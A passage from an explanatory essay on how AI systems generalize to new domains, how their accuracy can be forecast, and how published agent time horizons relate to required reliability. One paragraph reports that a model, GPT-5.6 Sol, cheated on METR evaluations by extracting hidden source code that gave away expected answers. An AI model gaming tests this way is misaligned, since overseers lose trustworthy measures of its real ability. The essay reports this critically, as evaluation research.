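| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every agent improved greatly in the environment it was trained in and got worse in all the others, so the practical aim is to limit the harm. Training in SciWorld did the least harm overall, and training in ALFWorld did the most.

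Surface similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving and using objects in rooms, yet the agent trained in ALFWorld did worst in SciWorld, behind the agents trained on shopping and pushing boxes. Liu and colleagues suggest that transfer depends more on how much information the agent has to read at each step and how long a plan it needs. An observation in ALFWorld averages 1,572 characters, about half as many as in the other environments.

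The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from only four environments, and the average number of steps, the researchers' measure of planning, barely differs between ALFWorld (42.0) and SciWorld (43.5). The agent from ALFWorld had also improved the most in its own environment, so it may simply have specialised more. To check this, the researchers trained the Sokoban agent for longer, until its own gain exceeded the ALFWorld agent's. It still did better than the ALFWorld agent in WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), but its success rate in SciWorld fell to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%. The researchers call the evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

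They also tested the idea about information more directly by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent read in about half of its practice attempts. Across both starting versions and three training environments, these distractors raised success in other environments in 11 of 15 comparisons, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. For example, the mid-trained agent succeeded in 25.8% of ALFWorld tasks after practising in WebShop with distractors, and in 17.0% after practising there without them. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, however, the agent that practised with distractors still did worse than before any practice. Too many distractors also make the original task hard to learn.

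Step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect. After practising in ALFWorld, the mid-trained agent succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it wrote out its reasoning before each action, but only 1.0% if it did not. A developer who looked only at the training environment could easily miss this. When agents practised in Sokoban, the one without reasoning succeeded in 74.8% of the puzzles, against 49.8% for the one with reasoning, but its success rate in ALFWorld was less than half that of the other agent. However, agents that practised in WebShop did better in Sokoban without reasoning.

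When trained in another environment, the mid-trained version lost less of its performance in WebShop, which the mid-training data covered, than the version without mid-training, but it lost more in Sokoban, which the data did not cover. After training in Sokoban, success in WebShop fell from 38.3% to 34.0% with mid-training and from 34.4% to 15.0% without it. After training in WebShop, success in Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with mid-training and stayed about level without it (12.5% before, 12.8% after). A developer who doesn't know the target domain should therefore make the mid-training data as broad as possible.

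Changes within one environment can be much easier to handle. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents trained in ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested in rooms they had never seen. One agent's success rate fell from 89.1% to 82.8%. The other, which had lost reward during training whenever an action revealed nothing new, fell only from 95.3% to 94.5%, a difference of one task in 128. "Unseen" can therefore mean a new kitchen with the same rules or a different kind of task, and success in the first is weak evidence of success in the second.

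### A planner that failed outside its training domains

In the agent study, performance in new environments fell but did not disappear. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete failure in new domains. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, to write plans, using 40,000 examples from ten domains. Each problem formally described the available actions, the conditions each action requires, and the goal. For example, a plan might move trucks between depots until every package has arrived. A program checked whether each new plan obeyed the rules and reached the goal.

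The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of 1,000 new problems from the ten domains, but for none of 500 problems from two new domains, Rover and Briefcase. The model's input included the rules of both new domains, and its plans were well formed and seldom broke an action's conditions. However, they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The valid-plan score does not measure this partial competence.

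The researchers then changed the way problems and plans looked without changing their logic. When they trained and tested a model with arbitrary symbols instead of meaningful names, the share of valid plans in the familiar domains fell to 71.4%. In the Maintenance domain, it fell from 98% to zero. Removing the step numbers and brackets from plans lowered the overall share to 72.2%, and the share in Blocksworld, a block-stacking domain, from 90% to 4%. Both results suggest that the model relied heavily on surface patterns, although the arbitrary symbols also changed from problem to problem, so the model lost the help of consistent names as well as meaningful ones.

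One possible cause was that the model had learned by imitating reference plans, which might have encouraged it to copy their form. The researchers therefore trained another version by reinforcement learning, with a reward for any plan that the checker accepted. It reached 78.1% in the familiar domains but still produced no valid plans in the new ones.

The experiment by Belcamino and colleagues shows that a model can score high on held-out problems from ten domains and still fail completely in an eleventh. They caution that they tested one small model on two new domains, and that a transferable ability to plan may appear only with a larger model or many more training domains. Today's leading models are far larger, so the experiment doesn't show what they can do.

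### When training on conversation improves mathematics

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on competition mathematics, where a program rewarded correct final answers. Another was trained on open-ended conversation, where the reward was a score for the whole response from a reward model trained on human preferences.

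| Test | Before | Mathematics practice | Conversation practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

Conversation practice improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics practice did, but mathematics practice left the model far worse at conversation than conversation practice did. Another language model judged the conversations. With a different judge, the scores were lower (8.9% and 21.9%), but the order was the same.

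The two copies differed in both prompts and rewards, so Yin and colleagues also varied these separately. Training with the reward model on mathematics prompts gave a conversation score of 34.3%, little better than with the answer-checking program. The score rose to 47.8% when the prompts were questions from many academic subjects, and to 61.2% when they were conversation prompts. Training on the academic questions with a checker for final answers gave a conversation score of only 35.1%. A high conversation score therefore required both suitable prompts and a suitable reward, whereas either kind of reward was enough for most of the improvement in mathematics.

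This result doesn't contradict the planning study, because the planner had to solve problems in domains where it had shown no ability, while the conversation model solved 71.6% of the MATH500 problems before practice. Practice on only 1,000 conversation prompts raised its score to 76.4%, which accounted for more than half of its eventual gain. So few conversations can hardly have taught it much mathematics, and probably helped it make better use of what it had learned in pretraining. The conversation study also covers only single responses, so it doesn't show that conversation practice would help an agent in SciWorld.

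### More training homes

*π0.5* (2025), a study by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, measured how performance changes as developers add domains of the same kind, which none of the experiments above did. The study varied the number of homes in the training data for a wheeled robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms, then tested the robot in other homes. Performance rose with the number of training homes and, at about 100, came close to that of a version trained with data from the test homes.

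The robot's training data also included data from other kinds of robot and from the web. Removing the data from other robots made performance worse, and the web data mattered most when the robot handled kinds of object missing from its other training data. Training in 100 homes may therefore not be enough without these other sources. The company tested its own system, and only on a small set of chores. An office or a hospital ward might need a new set of training locations.

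### Do larger models simply make more of the world familiar?

A model trained on most of the public internet has already seen something similar to almost any ordinary task, so its success in a "new" domain might mean only that the domain was not new to it. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) investigates this possibility for images by splitting the pictures in five DomainBed datasets by how closely a pretrained model already matched each picture with its label. Recent methods did well on the closely matched pictures, but every method tested struggled with the rest. This suggests that much of the progress on DomainBed since 2020 came from better pretraining.

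However, a model seems to need to have learned the material well, not just to have been exposed to it. Rover is a public planning benchmark, and Qwen3's pretraining data may well have included descriptions of it, but the small planner still failed completely on it.

Wang and colleagues accept that larger models handle many unfamiliar inputs better, but argue that no model can store a fact that dates from after its training or appears only in a private document. To fill such gaps, they recommend systems that can look things up, use a calculator, or pass a case to a person. They do not test this experimentally, but their argument is convincing for missing facts, though less so for missing skills, which a model might be able to build from skills it already has.

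The main reason to doubt that familiarity explains everything is that a system may succeed on new combinations of familiar parts. A robot in an unseen home, for example, meets familiar things, such as plates and a sink, in an arrangement that nobody has recorded. If every such combination counts as familiar, the explanation fits any success and predicts nothing. Some direct evidence of more general learning comes from the Othello network, whose internal picture of the board worked even for positions outside its training distribution. And if Richens and Everitt's theorem is a guide, a system that copes with a wide enough range of shifts must have learned something about causes.

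A decisive test of whether a model succeeds through familiarity or understanding would need a domain that is definitely absent from its training data. Outsiders can rarely arrange such a test, because many developers don't disclose their training data. The distinction matters little to patients when a widely trained model is used on retinal photographs from one more clinic, because its training data probably include similar ones. It matters much more for a disease that nobody has photographed before, or for a hospital's unpublished procedures. In those domains, a high score on public tests is weak evidence that even a very large model will perform well.

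## Predicting performance in the new domain before collecting answers from it

After choosing a system, a team would like to estimate its accuracy in the target domain before paying experts for the correct answers. The impossibility theorems rule out a guarantee that the estimate will be accurate, but it can still be useful if real shifts are more regular than the contrived ones in the proofs.

### How large the drops have been

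*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets from practical applications to measure the effect of real shifts. The table shows how ordinarily trained networks scored on three of them.

| Task | Measure | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Name the animals in photographs from new wildlife cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
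| Identify land use in satellite images from later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |

For each species, the F1 score combines how many of its animals the network finds with how often the network is right when it names that species. Macro F1 averages these scores over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

For the slides and the cameras, the in-distribution score was measured on held-out cases from the training hospitals or cameras. This comparison could mislead if the new hospital's slides were harder. The risk is smaller for the cameras, because the researchers divided 323 of them at random. For the satellite images, they kept the test set the same and changed the training data. One network learned only from images taken before 2013, and another from a mixture that included images from the test period. The 16-point gap between them therefore comes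 from the difference in training data.

These drops are larger than a team should expect from a typical shift, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops. They left out several real shifts that did little harm to performance, such as a change of location for systems that recognise objects on the road. The scores also come from networks that were standard around 2020, so they do not forecast how current systems will perform.

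### A line through many models

A large drop in accuracy can still be predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They varied the settings, the length of training and the amount of training data. For each pair of domains, they plotted every model's accuracy in the target domain against its accuracy in the source domain.

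On many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. For the satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in target scores among 162 models. The points could have scattered over a wide band without exceeding Ben-David and colleagues' ceiling on target error.

The line is straightest when the axes are rescaled. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a line through ordinary percentages can hold only over a limited range. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The value grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. On these axes the line is

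Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives fitted values of a and b for several shifts. One shift is from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, to CIFAR-10.1, a second test set that other researchers built by the same procedure. For this shift, a is 0.842 and b is −0.216. The forecast for a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 takes three steps.

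1. Convert the source accuracy: Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645.
2. Apply the line: 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 = 1.169.
3. Convert back: Φ(1.169) = 0.879, so the forecast is 87.9%.

The same line gives 80.6% for a network with 90% source accuracy, and 95.9% for one with 99%.

Fitting the line requires target labels, but forecasting a new model's target score then requires only its source score. A company that has tested eight versions of the retinal screener at a clinic could forecast the ninth version's score there this way. Miller and colleagues think it reasonable to expect a line on similar shifts too, but its slope and offset could differ at another clinic.

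### Shifts that break the line

Accuracies on the tissue slides do not follow such a line. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the training hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on slides from the new one, where guessing would score 50% because half the slides contained tumours. The scatter remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model. Strong random changes to the training images reduced but did not remove it. The 100 copies of BERT showed a similar scatter on sentences with subject and object swapped.

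A plain description of the shift may not show whether a line exists. When Miller and colleagues added fog to the CIFAR-10 pictures, the line accounted for 99% of the variation. It accounted for only 44% when they added random noise independently to each pixel, but 93% when they gave the noise the same covariance as the pictures, meaning that its pixel values varied together in the same way.

Pretraining can also change the relation. On the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of pictures, followed a different line from networks trained from scratch, but both groups followed the same line on the satellite images. A line fitted to models with different pretraining may therefore be unreliable for forecasting a pretrained system's performance.

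### Confidence with a threshold

Other methods need no target labels. A neural network usually gives each possible answer a probability, and its confidence is the probability of the answer it outputs. The simplest forecast of accuracy is the average confidence over the unlabelled target cases. However, networks are often overconfident in a new domain, which makes this forecast too high.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) counts confident cases instead. Suppose the screener gets 110 of 2,000 held-out hospital photographs wrong, an error rate of 5.5%. The team finds the confidence threshold that exactly 110 of the photographs fall below, say 0.80. These need not be the 110 that the screener got wrong, because only the number has to match. The team then runs the screener on 2,000 unlabelled photographs from the community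 clinic. If 240 have a confidence below 0.80, the forecast error rate is 12%.

In the researchers' tests, the average gap between predicted and true accuracy was 0.8 percentage points on natural shifts from ImageNet and 2.7 points on the satellite images. These figures come from a version that uses all the probabilities, not just the highest, after recalibration on source data. The gap was much larger, from 6.6 to 18.3 points on four datasets, when the target images showed new subtypes of familiar classes. An example would be a network that learned "dog" from some breeds and had to recognise others.

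Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can predict accuracy correctly under every shift. Someone with unlabelled cases from the target domain and full knowledge of the source domain can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in the target only if their assumptions about the shift allow just one possible relation between inputs and answers there.

Suppose the screener, which raised 135 alarms per 1,000 patients at the hospital, raises 67 per 1,000 at the community clinic. If the only change is that the rate of disease is 2% instead of 10%, then 18 of those alarms are correct and overall accuracy is 94.9%. But the clinic may instead have fewer photographs of the sort that raise an alarm, with each sort indicating disease as often as before. In that case two thirds of the alarms are still correct, about 45 of the 67, and accuracy is 96.7%. Both explanations give the same number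 of alarms, so the team needs to know something about the patients to choose between them.

### Agreement between models

Two models agree on a case if they give the same answer, so a team can count agreements without knowing the right answers. Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks agreed in the source and target domains, and plotted the results on the rescaled axes. When the networks' accuracies lay on a line, their agreement rates usually lay on nearly the same line. A team can therefore estimate the line's coefficients, a and b, from agreement rates and use them to forecast target accuracy from source accuracy.

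For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205, which gives a forecast of 88.6% for the network with 95% source accuracy. The accuracy line gave 87.9%. The team can use copies saved at different stages of a single training run instead of training many networks, though this works slightly less well.

A team can check whether the method is likely to work, because if the agreements do not lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. For the tissue slides, the agreement line accounted for only 23% of the variation, so a team would have known not to rely on the forecast. A refined version of the method had an average error of 5.5 points on the slides, against 1.3 points on the satellite images. Thresholded confidence did worse on the slides in the same comparison, with an average error of 11.9 points.

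Passing the check does not ensure a good forecast. On CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set, the agreement line is almost perfectly straight. For a network with 95% source accuracy, that line gives 87.6%, but the line fitted to true accuracies gives 83.6%. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines match only for neural networks, and no one has fully explained why they match.

### Ten methods on 29 datasets

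*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten forecasting methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the method ranks the models correctly by their accuracy in the new domain, about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 if its ranking is exactly reversed. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points could still score 1, so the scores show how well a method helps choose between models, not how large its errors are.

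A method counted as effective on a dataset if its correlation was above 0.7. Four methods met that standard on about half the datasets or more.

| Method | Datasets above 0.7 | Satellite images | Wildlife cameras | Tissue slides | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between models | 20 of 29 | 0.86 | 0.51 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| Confidence with a threshold | 19 of 29 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
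| Distance between predicted answers and source answers (COTT) | 18 of 29 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.67 | −0.85 |
| Stability of answers under small changes to the input | 15 of 27 | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.51 | −0.79 |

None of the other six methods was effective on more than seven datasets. Nine of the ten methods did well on the CIFAR pictures with artificial damage, such as noise. Earlier studies relied mostly on this kind of damage, which probably made the methods look more dependable than they are.

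The negative numbers are more worrying than the low ones, because a team that followed those rankings would tend to pick the worse models. The chest X-ray dataset is one of three whose training data contain a strong spurious correlation, a link between the right answer and something irrelevant. Yu and colleagues tested the models on a group for which the link fails.

In another of the three, the network must decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Most of the blond people in the training data are women and most of the men have dark hair, so networks learn to use sex as a shortcut. When shown a blond man, they often answer "not blond" with high confidence. A method based on confidence then counts the wrong answer as probably correct. Methods based on agreement between networks can fail in a similar way, because networks that have learned the same shortcut make the same mistake.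 A model that relies more heavily on the shortcut may be more confident and less accurate, which would explain a reversed ranking.

To check whether small group size alone caused the problem, the researchers tested five methods separately on each of seven kinds of object in PACS, where no strong spurious correlation defines the groups. The average correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across the seven kinds. This supports their view that the shortcuts are largely the cause.

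### Forecasts for language models and agents

The methods above mostly concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers. An agent that repairs software has no such list, and its success depends heavily on the particular task. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapt a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, and calculates

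chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

An agent has a 73% chance of success when its ability exceeds a task's difficulty by 1, and a 27% chance when its ability falls short by 1. The method splits ability into one part for the language model and another for its scaffold, the tools and instructions around the model. For a task that no agent has tried, the method estimates difficulty from features of the task's description, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution.

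The method's score is how often it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen successful attempt than to a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would score 0.5. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the method scored 0.76 when it had learned from agents' results on other tasks in the set. When it had learned only from other benchmarks, its best score was 0.70, while a simple baseline that used only each language model's past success rate scored 0.57. On GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster, the method scored 0.79 when it had learned from other GSO tasks and at best 0.74 when it had learned only from other benchmarks, while the baseline scored 0.64.

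Ge and colleagues call the forecasts for unseen benchmarks a coarse first estimate. Those benchmarks still consist of programming tasks, and the method already had results for the same language models and scaffolds, so predicting performance on a different kind of work would be a harder test. A team in a new domain may also have no reference solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of repair tasks, using only the problem descriptions lowered the score for new tasks from 0.85 to 0.79.

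*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tries to predict a model's benchmark score from a written description of the task and the experimental set-up. It proposes using these predictions to decide which benchmarks are worth building or running first, but not as a substitute for running them.

### What to do with a forecast

Suppose the screener's team has three versions, with forecast accuracies of 93%, 91% and 74% at the community clinic. The two-point gap between the best versions is a poor reason to choose one over the other, because it is well within the errors these methods made on the tissue slides. The third version is so far behind that the team could reasonably drop it and spend the labelling budget on the other two. A low forecast is often better grounds for rejecting a system than a high one is for accepting it, because a system that confidently uses a shortcut gets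 too high a forecast.

Even a perfect forecast of accuracy would not be enough for the team to choose between versions. Only 2% of the clinic's patients have the disease, so a program that never raised an alarm would be right about 98% of them and would rank above the real screener on accuracy. The team needs to know what share of the sick patients each version misses, and measuring that requires correct diagnoses for patients at the clinic. Those diagnoses are also the only direct way to check the forecast.

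A modest number of labelled cases can be more informative than a forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, Ge and colleagues predicted the ability of new combinations of familiar language models and scaffolds. The prediction was about as accurate as an estimate from ten randomly chosen tasks, and after about 40 tasks it gave no further advantage. The screener's team would need many more than 40 cases, because 40 patients at the community clinic would include, on average, fewer than one with the disease.

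## Setting the error rate that can be accepted

Once the screener's team has correct diagnoses for some of the clinic's patients, it can measure an error rate, but it still has to judge whether that rate is low enough. That depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort it would take to catch one.

### The cost of errors against the cost of review

Suppose a company uses a program to read invoices and enter the amounts in its accounts. It costs $2 to have a clerk check an entry, and an error that nobody catches costs $100 on average. If a share p of the entries is wrong, leaving them unchecked costs an average of 100p dollars per entry, so skipping the check is cheaper when the error rate is below 2%.

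This assumes that the clerks catch every error. If they catch only 80%, a check prevents 80p dollars of loss per invoice, and the limit becomes 2/80, or 2.5%. In general,

highest acceptable error rate = cost of review / (cost per error × share of errors caught)

The acceptable error rate is higher when reviewers catch fewer errors. Each error does as much harm as before, but review prevents fewer of them, so it is less often worth paying for. At an error rate of 5%, errors in 1,000 unchecked invoices would cost the company $5,000. Checking them all would cost $2,000 and leave ten errors costing another $1,000, for a total of $3,000.

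The rule determines whether to review the program's work, but not whether to use the program at all. Suppose a clerk can also enter an invoice from scratch for $5 and gets 1% of them wrong, which brings the expected cost to $6 per invoice. The program with review costs 2 + 20p dollars, which is less than $6 only if p is below 20%. The company should then use the program without review if p is at most 2.5%, with review if p is between 2.5% and 20%, and not at all if p is higher.

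### When a few errors carry most of the cost

The $100 in this example is an average, and the cost of an error can vary widely between invoices. Suppose 1% of the invoices are large, and an error costs $9,010 on a large invoice and $10 on a small one. The average is still $100, but with clerks who catch everything, the limit is 20% for small invoices and about 0.02% for large ones. If the program misreads 5% of each kind, the costs per 1,000 invoices are as follows.

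| Policy | Review | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Review everything | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Review only the ten large invoices | $20 | $495 | $515 |

A small trial would probably miss the problem. In a random sample of 200 invoices, there is a 90% chance that the program misreads no large ones. The company would then see only $10 errors, set its limit at 20%, and conclude that 5% was well below it.

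The screener has the same difficulty. Per 1,000 patients at the community clinic, it raises 49 false alarms and misses two people with the disease. If a false alarm costs $100 and a miss costs $50,000, the two misses account for 95% of the total cost. Of the 933 patients without an alarm, only 0.21% have the disease. But if a second reader charges $20 per photograph and catches 80% of the misses, the limit is 20/40,000, or 0.05%. The clinic should pay for the second reader, even though the screener is right about 99.8% of these patients. (This leaves out the second reader's own false alarms.)

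Expected cost is also a poor guide when a single error could bankrupt the company, because the company would then lose the savings on later invoices.

### How errors compound over many steps

An agent's task may have many steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A five-step demonstration would succeed about 95% of the time, so this problem would be easy to miss.

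To complete 100 steps with 90% reliability, an agent needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%, per step. If a failed task costs $100 and checking the result costs $2, skipping the check makes financial sense only if the agent completes at least 98% of tasks, which requires a success rate of about 99.98% per step.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent can't recover from a failed step. If an agent instead gets every step right in 99 tasks out of 100 and every step wrong in the other one, its average success rate per step is still 99%, and its success rate on whole tasks is also 99%. A per-step average is therefore not enough to predict how often an agent will complete a task.

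### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Real tasks seldom divide into equal steps, so researchers often measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method. They paid professionals to attempt software and research tasks, took the typical time of those who succeeded, and had agents try each task about eight times. For each agent they then fitted the curve

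chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. The number β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The latest 50% horizons are long but imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

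For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated. METR (2026) found that in one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR does not consider any figure in this range a reliable measure of the model's ability.

In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of its results second-hand from The Information. By this account, METR has added much longer tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgement.

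These figures do not describe work in general. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks have clear criteria for success and are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that horizons across all economically valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. The human times also come from people new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. At that ratio, a 12-hour task might take a maintainer 40 minutes to about two and a half hours.

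Agents do less well on everyday work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had roughly doubled or more since March. The essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* attributes much of the gap to benchmarks that favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong. OpenAI's figures are its own estimates, but they come from work that people needed done, so they may be a better guide for a team planning similar work.

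A 50% horizon also uses a success rate far below the 98% needed when a review costs $2 and an error costs $100. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Anyone who wants such a figure has to extrapolate from lower success rates.

### Extrapolating with a constant rate of failure

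*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simple way to extrapolate an agent's success rate to tasks of other lengths. It proposes that the hazard, the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task given that it has not failed yet, is constant throughout the task, with minutes counted in human working time. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

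Under this model, the horizon at success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. The ratio is about a third for 80% and about one seventieth for 99%. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay would be a little under two years.

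The 80% prediction can be compared with measured horizons for three models on METR's original tasks. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that quotes METR, and the Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
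|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord considered the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be within the margin of error, which was reasonable for one noisy measurement. But all three measured horizons are shorter than the constant-hazard rule predicted, and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 is less than a third of the prediction. The rule overestimated how long a task these models could complete reliably.

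### Does the rate of failure fall during a task?

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He had seen a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. It was typically about 0.6 for models and about 0.37 for people. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

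If the hazard falls as a task goes on, an agent does better than the constant-hazard model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The table shows the effect for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 52 min | 1 h 49 min |
| 90% | 1 h 49 min | 31 min |
| 98% | 21 min | 2 min |
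| 99% | 10 min | 37 seconds |

METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizon is 20 times as long. Ord leans towards the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". A team that needs 98% or 99% success should therefore test short tasks of its own rather than calculate the longest permissible task from a published 50% horizon.

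The claim that hazard falls during a task is also in doubt. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the same curves can arise because some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

For example, suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within every task. Yet the average success rate falls by 27% as task length increases from zero to one hour, and by only 4.5% as it increases from eight to nine hours. At eight hours, the agent almost always fails the hard tasks, so nearly all its successes are on easy ones. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works.

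METR's results for GPT-5 are direct evidence of such differences. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao proves that any curve of METR's form can come entirely from constant hazards if its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The same curve is also compatible with a hazard that rises within each task, so more data of the same sort would not distinguish between the two explanations.

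Repeated runs of the same task add the missing information, under some assumptions. If hazard is constant within a task, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as once at a two-hour task. In the example with hard and easy tasks, both chances are 58%. Succeeding twice at the short task is less likely than succeeding once at the long one if hazard falls within a task, and more likely if it rises.

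Zhao applied this idea to METR's records of individual runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For five leading models in METR's older data, pairs of runs from separate batches favoured a rising hazard over a constant or falling one. In the newer data, nine of ten leading models showed the same pattern in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human attempts.

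The method assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, and that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. To draw conclusions about what happens during a task, Zhao must also assume that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't confirm this, because they never include the same task at two lengths. Difficulty for agents may instead grow faster than the time people need. Zhao's argument against reading a falling hazard from the curves is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rising one.

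### A study that varied the length of the same task

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four families of artificial tasks of varying length. In one family, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one node at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of two and four links, but its success rate fell to 87% with eight links and 13% with sixteen. With a constant hazard per link, the rate for sixteen would be about 76%, the square of 87%.

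Across the longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but accuracy could fall even if the hazard, which is the chance of a first failure, stayed constant. The average includes steps taken after an earlier mistake, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from mistakes.

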